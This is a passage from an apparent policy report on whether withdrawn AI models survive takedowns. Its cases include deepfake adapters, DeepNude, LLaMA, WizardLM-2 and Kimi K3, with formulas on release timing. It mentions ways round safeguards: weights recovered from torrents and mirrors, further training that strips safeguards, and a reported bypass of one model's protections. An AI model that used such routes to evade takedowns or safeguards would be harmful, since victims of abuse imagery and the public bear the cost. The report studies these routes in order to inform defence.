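This evidence is thin, but it is consistent with what disappointed users wrote in the first days after the ban. For some weeks or months, some people couldn't get particular adapters they wanted. By early 2026, the shortage had eased for people on the board that the CISPA team studied, because they had working links to hundreds of deleted models. Nobody has measured what happened to people who used to browse Civitai and never joined such a board.

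### The closure of MrDeepFakes

The best before-and-after measurements concern a different kind of takedown. MrDeepFakes was a website where people published sexual deepfakes, mainly of celebrities, and taught each other how to make them. At its peak it reportedly had 13 million visitors a month, according to Turner's *Notorious Deepfake Porn Site Mr. Deepfakes Shuts Down for Good*. It closed on 5 May 2025. Its operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had cut them off permanently and that they had lost data, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The closure removed a meeting place and a store of videos, so it is only a partial guide to what happens when a host removes models.

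Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for effects of the closure on 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B. They could not separate these effects from those of the Take It Down Act, which the US House of Representatives had passed a week before the closure, so they treated the two events as one shock, dated 28 April.

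They used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the shock. For each site, they looked for a mixture of its other pornographic sections, say 40 per cent of one and 60 per cent of another, whose weekly activity had matched that of the section carrying sexual fakes before 28 April. They then compared the mixture with the real section over the next 23 weeks. To see whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the exercise for each of the other sections as if the shock had hit that one, and ranked the results by how far each section had departed from its estimate.

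| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

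Five of the seven measures rose, and each was further from its estimate than any comparison section was from its own. The other two showed no clear change. For scale, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes over its seven years, or about 134 a week. The extra posts on site A alone were more than five times that weekly rate.

The results rule out a large fall in posting on these sites, but they are weaker evidence that the shock caused the rise. On site A, the increase began in mid-March, before the House vote. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the comparison starts. With only ten sections to rank, even a first-place ranking would have a one-in-ten probability of occurring by chance.

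The comparison sections also contained mostly ordinary pornography. If image and video generators improved that summer, AI sections would have grown faster than the others even with MrDeepFakes still online. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the law "caused" some of the increases, but their design can't show that. They also counted posts and contributors, not viewers, so they can't tell whether MrDeepFakes' millions of visitors watched as many deepfakes elsewhere.

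Civitai's ban came in the fourth week of the period they measured. If the loss of its adapters had left these sites short of new pictures, posting should have dropped or at least stopped growing. The only negative figure is for celebrities on site B. A shortage of likeness models would show up there first, but the figure is within the range of chance, and uploaders may have stopped using the "celebrities" label.

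Activity on the 4chan board does not seem to have fallen afterwards. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected an average of about 10,300 posts a week from it between November 2024 and September 2025. The CISPA team's collection from the same board in early 2026 works out at about 13,700 posts a week, though in fewer threads. The two teams may not have collected posts in the same way.

People also regrouped after earlier closures. In 2018, Reddit banned its main deepfake community, which had over 90,000 subscribers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that many members moved to MrDeepFakes, which opened about a week after the ban. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) follows Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. When an internet provider blocked the forum in August 2022, discussion shifted at once to its Telegram channel, while a rival forum's traffic soon returned to its usual level. The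 closure badly disrupted Kiwi Farms, but its users mostly stayed together.

SWGfL, the British charity that runs the Revenge Porn Helpline, welcomed the closure as a milestone but called it "one small brick removed from a towering wall" (*Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*).

### Few makers, many requests

The CISPA study found that a few dozen regulars on 4chan make pictures for many other people. A takedown can therefore stop most people from using a model without preventing most of the pictures from being made.

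Suppose 50 regulars make 100 pictures a month each and 950 occasional users make five each, for a total of 9,750. A takedown that stops all the occasional users but none of the regulars cuts the number of people making pictures by 95 per cent. The number of pictures falls by 49 per cent if the occasional users give up, but stays the same if the regulars make all of those pictures for them.

The outcome depends on how many requests the regulars fulfil. At the CISPA team's rate of 22.6 per cent, output in the example would fall by 38 per cent. The rate was far lower on the board that Medeiros and colleagues studied, where they found a reply with a picture or a resource for 983 of 26,523 requests (3.7 per cent), and for only 62 of the 17,702 requests for pictures.

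Their rate of fulfilled requests is certainly too low. The software read only text, and most of its errors were missed labels, so it could easily miss a picture posted without comment. (The paper also describes a typical month as three fulfilled requests out of 100 to 200, which is inconsistent with 17,702 requests in under six months.) But both teams found that most requests went unanswered, so the regulars do not supply all the pictures that other people can't make themselves. An obstacle to casual users should therefore prevent some abuse, provided that they can't get the pictures elsewhere.

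Some of them learn to do it themselves. Medeiros and colleagues saw 172 named users post generated pictures. Of these, 71 had first appeared in another role, and 40 of those 71 had previously interacted with users who taught others. Many more people probably turn to a tool they can use without being taught.

### Tools that need no model file

Commercial websites that digitally undress people in photographs kept their visitors through both takedowns. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten of the leading sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. If Indicator chose the ten because they were large in October, the comparison leaves out any sites whose traffic had collapsed. Still, one of the best-known sites had doubled its traffic. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling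 Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a finding by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026.

General-purpose image editors offer the same capability. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an estimate that people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The CISPA team found 24,105 items on its 4chan board in 41 days. The counts use different definitions, but the gap is so wide that the use of one popular editor could easily hide any reduction Civitai achieved.

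In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the European non-profit AI Forensics studied image editors that anyone can use for free on Hugging Face. The site hosts small web apps called Spaces, which let visitors use a model in their browser window without downloading or installing anything. The researchers tested safeguards, capability and demand separately.

To look for safeguards, they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026 and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent showed any check on the output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. A language model can misread code, but it would have to be wrong very often to change this result.

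To test capability, they gave each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress her. They used no tricks to get around refusals. Seven of the nine complied.

To measure demand, the researchers put up decoy editing Spaces for a week, without advertising them as sexual. Each decoy recorded what the visitor submitted and returned an error message instead of a picture. The researchers received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, and a second AI model classified 73 per cent of them as sexual. Of these sexual requests, 83 per cent (about 650) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95 per cent of those attempts targeted women. Some 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, or about 50, involved a minor.

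The number of people behind the 1,081 submissions is unknown, because the researchers logged no accounts or addresses. Every attempt failed, so one visitor may have tried several wordings. The researchers checked only a sample of the classifications by hand, and they say it is unclear how many of the photographs showed real people. They call 73 per cent a lower bound because Spaces that advertise nudity would attract more such requests. That is reasonable for those Spaces, but a new and unknown editor may also attract people whom better-known services have refused, so the figure may be too high for image editors in general.

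Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6 per cent of the requests. Nearly all of these visitors had a photograph and needed a tool to edit it, so they would have been unaffected even if Civitai and every other host had destroyed all their models of celebrities.

A Space is also much easier to withdraw than a file because it runs on the host's machines. Its model may be downloadable, but most users of a one-click app are unlikely to set up their own copy. Most of the use that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded therefore depended on a service that Hugging Face could end, so it provides little evidence about whether published weights can be recalled.

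### What hosts have tried

In July 2025, a Hugging Face spokesperson did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company searched for abusive models itself or only waited for reports. A year later, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face what it had done about the findings on Spaces. She noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools, and had reportedly said that it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

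AI Forensics in effect replied a week later, in a 5 August update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that describes a prototype for automatically testing Spaces and identifying those able to produce such images. Testing an app once is a much smaller job than checking everything its users do, so the prototype does not refute Hugging Face's statement. But such testing may be enough for a site that wants to find the worst apps.

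For model files, the simplest measure is to keep the hash of every file removed for abuse and compare the hash of each new upload with the list. Hosts can also share these lists without sharing the models, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. Civitai could have given Hugging Face the hashes of all the likeness models it deleted in May 2025. None of the accounts of either company's response mentions such an exchange or a hash check at upload.

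Exact hashes would still miss any copy that somebody had altered, however slightly. For photographs, hosts get round this problem with perceptual hashes.

A host could do something comparable with adapters by comparing the numbers inside them. It can write out *BA*, the table that the removed adapter adds to a layer of the checkpoint, as one long list of numbers, *D*, do the same for the new upload to get *D′*, and compute

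*similarity* = (*D* · *D′*) / (|*D*| |*D′*|).

The result is 1 for identical tables, stays close to 1 after rounding or small edits, and should be near 0 for unrelated adapters. A human moderator could review the adapters with high scores. The method would miss a new adapter trained on different photographs of the same woman, so it would be most useful against mass re-uploading of old collections.

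Other companies kept helping the commercial sites. Indicator found that Meta had run more than 25,000 ads for nudification tools in 2025, and that six of the ten leading sites let visitors log in with a Google account. In October 2025 the provider of the nudification app mentioned most in a group of Reddit communities made a small change to its referral scheme, giving itself the right to cancel the credits that users earned by recruiting others. Medeiros and colleagues report that mentions of the app then fell sharply, though some users moved to alternatives.

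These takedowns were a fairly weak effort. Their results show what happens when one site removes its files while another hosts the copies and large companies keep sending customers to the substitutes.

### Laws against the tools

From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban will also cover systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them, and child sexual abuse material. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the European Parliament approved it on 16 June as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review. (Medeiros and colleagues say that the ban has been put off until at least December 2027. That is the date for the AI Act's separate duties on some high-risk systems.)

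A Space that undresses people is a working system, so it seems to fall under the ban, and an editor without safeguards may too. Uploading an adapter is a less clear case, because an adapter is not a working system by itself. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) presents the ban as likely to miss tools upstream of the apps. That may be right for weights alone, but it is too pessimistic about Spaces if regulators treat them as systems on the EU market.

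Britain's new offence targets distribution more directly. Transformer describes it as covering the supply of tools like the adapters on Hugging Face, which would include weights. It was not yet in force in June 2026, so it cannot explain anything researchers measured up to then.

The US Take It Down Act does not apply to people who make or share models, write guides or request pictures. Medeiros and colleagues found that some 4chan users knew this. Some moved their more extreme material to private encrypted groups because they believed the law did not apply there.

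Most of the available measurements predate enforcement. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the three sites were removing images, but their data end in September 2025, before the duty to remove them began in May 2026. They report that site A does not honour removal requests and that 4chan posts usually disappear on their own before anyone could process a request.

There is a little evidence that laws deter sexual deepfakes. Shultz, in *Who Gets Deepfaked*, searched about two dozen deepfake sites for the names of some 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. Legislators in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were less likely to appear. The results are preliminary, and with only eight countries the difference could easily come from language, fame or the habits of the sites' users. The laws also mostly punish people for images, so the finding is weak evidence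 about the effect of banning tools.

### Surviving copies or better models?

The evidence counts against describing Civitai's models as "permanently accessible." Working copies of many survived, but for a time some people who wanted them could not get them. Finding copies afterwards took contacts or knowledge that browsing Civitai had not required. How many people this stopped is unknown.

Total harm does not seem to have fallen, and every broad measure of activity was level or rising after the takedowns. This does not show that withdrawing a model achieves nothing, because much of the harm came from sources other than the withdrawn models. Newer checkpoints, video generators, commercial sites and free editors all became better or easier to use over the same months. Some pictures of famous women probably depended on surviving adapters. Private individuals are now the more common targets,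 and most of the evidence suggests that pictures of them were made with tools that need only one photograph.

Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing celebrities. Civitai deleted adapters of thousands of people, and volunteers saved only some of them. Better editors should have increased the number of fakes of celebrities whether or not their adapters survived. If takedowns work, the number of fakes should have grown more slowly for women whose adapters became unavailable than for equally famous women whose adapters survived. Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and the existing collections of forum posts contain much of the data for this comparison. Researchers would have to match the women carefully, because volunteers were more likely to save adapters of those in greatest demand.

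## Would larger and more dangerous models survive withdrawal in the same way?

DeepNude and the likeness models were small enough to run on a home computer. Governments worry most about large language models that might help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Companies have tried to withdraw a few language models after the weights got out, and these attempts are the nearest test of whether a larger, more dangerous one would also survive withdrawal.

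### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a week later someone posted a torrent link to the whole package on 4chan. CyberScoop soon found several torrents in circulation, and someone had proposed adding a link to one on Meta's own code page.

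People copied the four models even though they totaled about 236 GB at two bytes per parameter, more than 100 times the size of DeepNude's model files.

Meta had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA, so it could use copyright notices against copies. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a notice against a user's repository, which then went offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about one repository, adding that most of other users' copies of it also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

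The 5,000 likeness models on Hugging Face, whose subjects had no single company acting for them, faced no comparable action. But GitHub received Meta's notice 17 days after the torrent link appeared, and no host could shut down the torrents. Many of the 403 repositories may have contained only a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, since GitHub is built for code and Meta complained of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of LLaMA.

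Nobody seems to have counted the copies that remained. Meta had less and less reason to pursue them, since by 2025 it was publishing its most advanced models with open weights, as Özcan and colleagues note.

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published it on 15 April 2024 in three versions. Microsoft's announcement calls the largest, WizardLM-2 8x22B, the best open model in the team's own tests on highly complex tasks. A few hours later the models were gone from GitHub and Hugging Face. The team apologised the next day in a post that Android Authority reproduces, saying it had not released a model for months, did not know the new procedure, and had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relays a report that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must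 approve every model before publication, and tests whether it will, for example, create violent or disturbing content.

Several people had downloaded the model in those few hours, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The largest version was probably around 300 GB, judging by its name, and would have taken nearly seven hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. The first people to save it therefore probably had faster connections, and many of them were probably professionals.

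One of them was OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models on its servers for paying customers and had already put WizardLM-2 online when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, published after the withdrawal, still invited readers to try the model. They could use it without downloading anything, much as the Telegram bot's customers had done with what was probably DeepNude.

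WizardLM-2 is the best evidence against the idea that withdrawing a model very early can undo its release. Early withdrawal depends on few people having the file, which is true of an obscure adapter but not of a new Microsoft model that enthusiasts are waiting for. However, there is no sign that Microsoft asked anyone to remove the copies, and it declined to comment to 404 Media. As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the publisher took down its own copy, and nobody tested whether the hosts could have done more to remove the others.

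### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft withdrew another model the following year, this time because of misuse. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. On 5 September, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) announced that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that the company had removed the tool's code. The page does not describe the misuse, but it warns that realistic synthetic speech can be used for impersonation and fraud.

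Microsoft also deleted the larger version's weights from Hugging Face, and a volunteer had backed them up on the same site within a day. Microsoft had less power over these copies than Meta had over LLaMA's. It had published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them, and according to a mirror called *vibevoice-models*, that licence still applies. A company can use copyright against copies of leaked weights, but it gives up that option when it publishes them under a permissive licence.

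No one is known to have withdrawn published weights because the model turned out to help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or anything else on that scale. Meta's complaint about LLaMA concerned its property rights. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had not undergone a required test, and VibeVoice because of misuse that the company did not describe.

The closest event to the withdrawal of a larger, more dangerous model involved models that nobody outside the company could download. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both for every customer. According to the company's statement, quoted in PJ Media's *Why Did the Smartest AI in the World Just Go Dark?* (2026), the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable 5's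 safeguards. Anthropic was able to switch both models off abruptly and completely because they ran on servers it controlled. Rumours of a 3.4 TB torrent of Fable 5 soon spread, but PJ Media traced them to a prank.

There is no direct test of whether hazardous models would survive withdrawal in the same way, so the evidence has to come from image models. How well it applies depends on several differences between the two.

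### File size and hardware

At 100 megabits a second, DeepNude's 2.1 GB takes about 3 minutes to download. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 1 TB and takes about 22 hours at the same speed.

Some open-weight models are already larger than that. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The model takes up 1.56 TB on Hugging Face (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), just over half a byte per parameter, because Moonshot stores the weights in a compressed format. Downloading it takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits a second.

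Downloading a model this large is a nuisance for a curious person at home. The file fills most of a 2 TB disk, and anyone who doesn't particularly need the model will probably not bother. An organisation with a 10-gigabit line can download it in 21 minutes. It can also rent a machine in a data centre and download the model there, or get a copy on disk from someone else.

Size is a bigger obstacle to sharing the model. Home connections often upload more slowly than they download, and uploading one full copy of Kimi K3 at 20 megabits a second takes a week. Free public storage is also scarce. The makers of *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a compressed derivative, ask for donations because large checkpoints are expensive to host. If every parameter takes up 2.5 bits, as the name suggests, their version is still about 875 GB. If a model this large were withdrawn, fewer people would happen to have a copy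 than with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and fewer would be able to share it publicly.

Running the model is harder than storing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into small sub-networks and uses only some of them at a time. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the model selects 16 of 896 experts and uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. But the selection changes from token to token, so all the weights have to be kept where they can be read quickly. Holding them would take 20 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each.

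Someone with one computer could instead read the necessary weights from disk for every token. That means reading about 58 GB each time, which takes nearly 12 seconds on a disk that reads 5 GB a second. At that rate, a 1,000-word answer would take around four hours, whereas DeepNude needed 30 seconds for a finished picture. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would make answers faster, but hardly fast enough for the long series of attempts that a cyberattack requires.

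Most people who wanted to use a surviving copy of such a model would therefore have to rent hardware. Rental companies usually know who pays them, so the authorities could intervene through these companies, an option they don't have when someone makes fake nudes on a gaming computer.

None of this protects against a smaller model. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and they call size an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A model specialised in one part of biology may be far smaller than a general chatbot. If it fits on one graphics processor, it will spread much as the image models did.

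### Who keeps copies, and why

Many people who kept withdrawn image models were hobbyists who wanted their software to keep working, or volunteers who disliked seeing anything deleted. Large language models also have many respectable users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its investigation as an attack. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

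These users would be easier to persuade than people who collect likeness models. If a government showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, most companies and universities would probably delete it, and most commercial services would stop running it. OctoAI had much less reason to stop running a model that had only missed a toxicity test.

The people who still kept copies would mostly have stronger motives, and they might be less open about what they have. The regulars on 4chan gain recognition by sharing models, but a criminal group that shares a model for breaking into computers helps its rivals and attracts the police, so it has good reason to keep its copy secret. Hazardous weights could therefore survive in several places and still be very hard for an outsider to find.

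But this requires everyone who keeps a copy to stay discreet. Someone who believes all software should be free, or who enjoys the attention, can post a torrent, as someone did with LLaMA, and others can copy the weights before anyone traces the source.

### Hosts, laws and states

Hosts would probably act faster against a model that a government had declared dangerous than they did against models of actresses. The LLaMA notices show that GitHub can remove hundreds of repositories after one letter. Hosts could also search for the original files by hash, but this would miss compressed versions and torrents.

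Laws have only recently banned distributing nudification tools themselves, and most of the evidence from withdrawn image models dates from before those laws applied. Governments have begun to treat some AI capabilities as matters of national security. The order to Anthropic was an export control. China has proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The draft was open for public comment in October 2026.

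People may face a much heavier penalty for uploading controlled weights than for uploading a celebrity adapter, and would presumably be more hesitant to do it. But an export ban mainly restricts what leaves a country and does not by itself require anyone there to delete a file. Özcan and colleagues also warn against relying on licence terms, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

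States could also search much harder for copies. No police force seems to have tried to find every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For a model that could help kill large numbers of people, a government could monitor file-sharing networks, search homes and put pressure on companies that rent out computing power. Fake copies would also help the government by wasting the time of people trying to get the model. Someone could spend 35 hours downloading a fake, unless they knew the genuine files' hashes and could check the first pieces as they arrived.

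Other states are also likely to keep copies. An intelligence service that takes AI seriously has good reason to download every leading open-weight model on the day it is released, and no foreign government can make it delete the copy. A state can mostly frighten only its own residents into giving up a model, and they may not be the people it fears most.

### Time online and newer models

Moonshot had announced in advance that it would publish Kimi K3's weights, so anyone who wanted them could be ready to download them. To significantly limit the number of copies, Moonshot would have had to withdraw the weights within hours, and the WizardLM-2 case shows that even this can be too late.

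Governments may learn of a danger before a model's weights are released. On 23 July 2026, four days before Willison noted that K3's weights were available, the British and American AI testing institutes published their findings on its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether the model can develop a complete, working attack from a software vulnerability it is given. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. If the result had been alarming, the institutes could have asked Moonshot to delay the release, which is much easier than recalling a published file.

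Such tests won't find every danger. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which further training brought out harmful capabilities in models that had seemed relatively safe. When outsiders discover such a capability months after release, as many people may already have copies of the model as had copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 when Runway removed it.

Newer models also limit what a withdrawal can achieve, as 4chan's shift from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to newer checkpoints suggests. Among language models, Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, while Özcan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months. If a withdrawn model was the first open one with a dangerous ability, other open models could have it within a year or so.

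Developers may limit a model's abilities before releasing its weights. Moonshot says it removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to publish by 4 November 2026. In the company's own test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without this precaution. Nobody has independently confirmed these scores. The Indian Express reports that even the weakened model did better than its predecessor. A precaution of this size therefore slows the spread of hacking ability without stopping it.

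Becoming outdated may also matter less for a dangerous model than for a picture generator. A model that knows how to exploit particular software becomes less useful as people fix that software, but one that could guide someone through making a pathogen would be about as dangerous five years later, unless vaccines and controls on materials had improved. Most users would have moved on to newer models, but the old copy would still work for someone who only wanted to make a pathogen.

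### How many copies does serious harm require?

The harm from an image model is roughly proportional to how much people use it. If half as many people make fake nudes, and each makes as many as before, they make about half as many pictures. The worst harm feared from a dangerous model could come from a single successful attack, and the attackers would need only one copy of the model.

If *K* people have a model and each has an independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*. If 100,000 people have the model and each has a one-in-a-million chance, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. A takedown that leaves 1,000 of them with access reduces the risk to 0.1 per cent, so cutting access by 99 per cent cuts the risk by about 99 per cent.

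Now suppose that the danger comes from ten organised groups, each with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and that everyone else is harmless. The total risk is 9.6 per cent, almost the same as before. The takedown again stops 99 per cent of users, but it stops only two of the ten groups, because the other eight already have copies or know how to get them. The risk falls to 7.7 per cent, about four-fifths of what it was.

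The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real disagreement about who is likely to do serious harm. Someone who mainly fears impulsive loners with little money and no contacts should expect a takedown to help a good deal, because the 35-hour download and the need to rent processors would put many of them off. A takedown would probably help very little against governments or well-funded criminal and terrorist groups, because they are the most likely to have saved the model early and to own the hardware.

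Hazardous weights are therefore easier to suppress than image models, whether measured by copies or users, because fewer people keep them. But the people who do keep copies are the ones whose use of them matters most.

### From having the weights to causing harm

Someone with an undressing model needs little more than a home computer and a photograph to make an abusive picture. To make a biological weapon, someone with a hazardous language model would still have to obtain materials, do difficult laboratory work and avoid being caught.

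Suppose a group has a 90 per cent chance of getting a surviving copy, a 50 per cent chance of running it well enough to be useful, a 10 per cent chance of managing the materials and laboratory work with its help, and a 20 per cent chance of carrying out the attack undetected. If each figure assumes the earlier steps succeeded, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.9 per cent. A takedown that cuts the first figure to 60 per cent lowers the overall chance by a third, to 0.6 per cent. If controls on materials halve the third figure instead, the overall chance falls to 0.45 per cent, so in this example they reduce the risk more than the imperfect takedown does.

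The model is hazardous because it can weaken some of these barriers. A cyberattack may face few barriers, because everything happens on computers and the model can write the code and operate the tools itself. Hacking models therefore resemble the image models more than biological models do. However, the institutes' test of Kimi K3 covers only part of an attack, because the model is given a vulnerability to start from.

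Built-in safeguards can't be relied on. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo them in any model, and that people have already done this to thousands of open text models.

Private use also raises the chance that an attack goes undetected. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because it oversees the closed system Claude runs on. A group running a surviving copy of a model on its own machines would have no such oversight.

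The table shows how each difference would change a hazardous model's chances of surviving withdrawal, compared with the image models. It assumes a model about as large as Kimi K3. The entries are judgements, because nobody has measured any of them for such a model.

| Feature | Withdrawn image models | Large hazardous model | Survival | Findability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File size | Minutes to download | A day or more to download | Slightly less likely | Lower, because few can host it | Less casual use |
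| Hardware | A home computer | About 20 large graphics processors, owned or rented | Slightly less likely | Little change | Much less casual use, little change for organisations |
| Keepers | Many hobbyists and collectors | Fewer, with stronger motives | Still very likely | Lower if they stay discreet | Less in total, more of it by dangerous people |
| Hosts' willingness | Slow and patchy | Probably greater | Little change | Lower | Less |
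| Legal penalties | Mostly for the images | Possibly severe for sharing the weights | Slightly less likely | Lower | Less where the law reaches |
| State effort | Little sign of any | Potentially very large | Little change, because other states keep copies | Much lower | Less by residents, little change for foreign states |
| Time online before withdrawal | Four days to 22 months for DeepNude and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Hours if a test was missed, months if a danger emerges late | Very likely even after hours | Higher the longer it was online | Higher the longer it was online |
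| Newer models | Users moved on within a few years | Open rivals may catch up within about a year | Less likely over time | Lower over time | Falls for hacking, may persist for biology |

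## What does the record imply for decisions to release weights?

A developer with a finished model can release the weights now or test for a few more months first. Waiting delays access to a useful model, so it makes sense only if the tests might find a hazard that the developer couldn't deal with after release. The decision therefore depends partly on recall effectiveness, the share of a release's harm that a later withdrawal averts.

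### When is it worth waiting?

Let *p* be the chance that a delay reveals a serious hazard, *L* the loss from releasing a model with that hazard, and *r* recall effectiveness. Let *B* be the benefit of release and *c* the part of *B* lost by delay. Suppose the developer cancels the release if it finds the hazard, and people keep all of *B* after a withdrawal because they keep their copies.

Releasing now is worth *B* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L* on average. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* − *c*), because the developer then releases the model only if the tests find nothing. Waiting is better when

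*p*(1 − *r*)*L* > *pB* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

The left side is the expected loss that waiting prevents. The right side is the benefit that waiting gives up, which is all of *B* if the hazard turns up and only *c* if it doesn't.

As an illustration, take *p* = 0.05, *L* = 1,000, *B* = 50 and *c* = 5. The right side is then 7.25. If a withdrawal achieves nothing (*r* = 0), the left side is 50 and the developer should wait. If a withdrawal averts 90 per cent of the harm, the left side is 5 and the developer should release at once. The answer flips near *r* = 0.86. These numbers are invented, and the flipping point moves a long way when they change:

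| Change to the example | Waiting is better if *r* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.86 |
| *p* is 0.01 | 0.46 |
| *p* is 0.005 | Not better at any *r* |
| *L* is 10,000 | 0.99 |
| *L* is 200 | 0.28 |
| *L* is 100 | Not better at any *r* |
| *c* is 20 | 0.57 |

Even a completely irreversible release can be the right choice if the tests are unlikely to find anything or the loss would be small.

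Whether to delay release depends as much on the quality of the tests as on the model. A hazard that the tests miss causes about the same loss whether or not the developer waits, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. If one model in ten is hazardous and the tests detect half of the hazards, *p* is 0.05. If they detect only one in twenty, *p* is 0.005, and the drawbacks of delay outweigh its benefits.

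Nobody has measured *r* for the withdrawn image models, but nothing in their history suggests a value near 0.86. DeepNude's probable successor was still growing a year after the app was withdrawn, and Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 only after 22 months. Civitai's ban made some models hard to get for a while, so *r* was probably above zero in that case, although total abuse did not visibly fall.

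A more determined effort might do better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that stopping downloads "can still slow proliferation", and that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Users may not switch, though, as Stable Diffusion 2.0 showed. A developer deciding whether to publish also can't count on such an effort, because the effort depends on hosts and governments that may not cooperate. Nor can it begin until somebody discovers the hazard. If half the harm happens before then, *r* cannot exceed 0.5, and in the original example the developer should wait.

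The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a developer has little reason to do so, because the losses from a nudification model fall mainly on the people in the pictures. A developer that received the whole benefit but bore only 5 per cent of the loss would compare 2.5 with 7.25 and release at once, even at *r* = 0. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an Arkansas law that shifts some of the loss to developers. Since April 2025 the state has been able to sue the developer of an image generator that people used for deepfakes, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

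### The case for testing first

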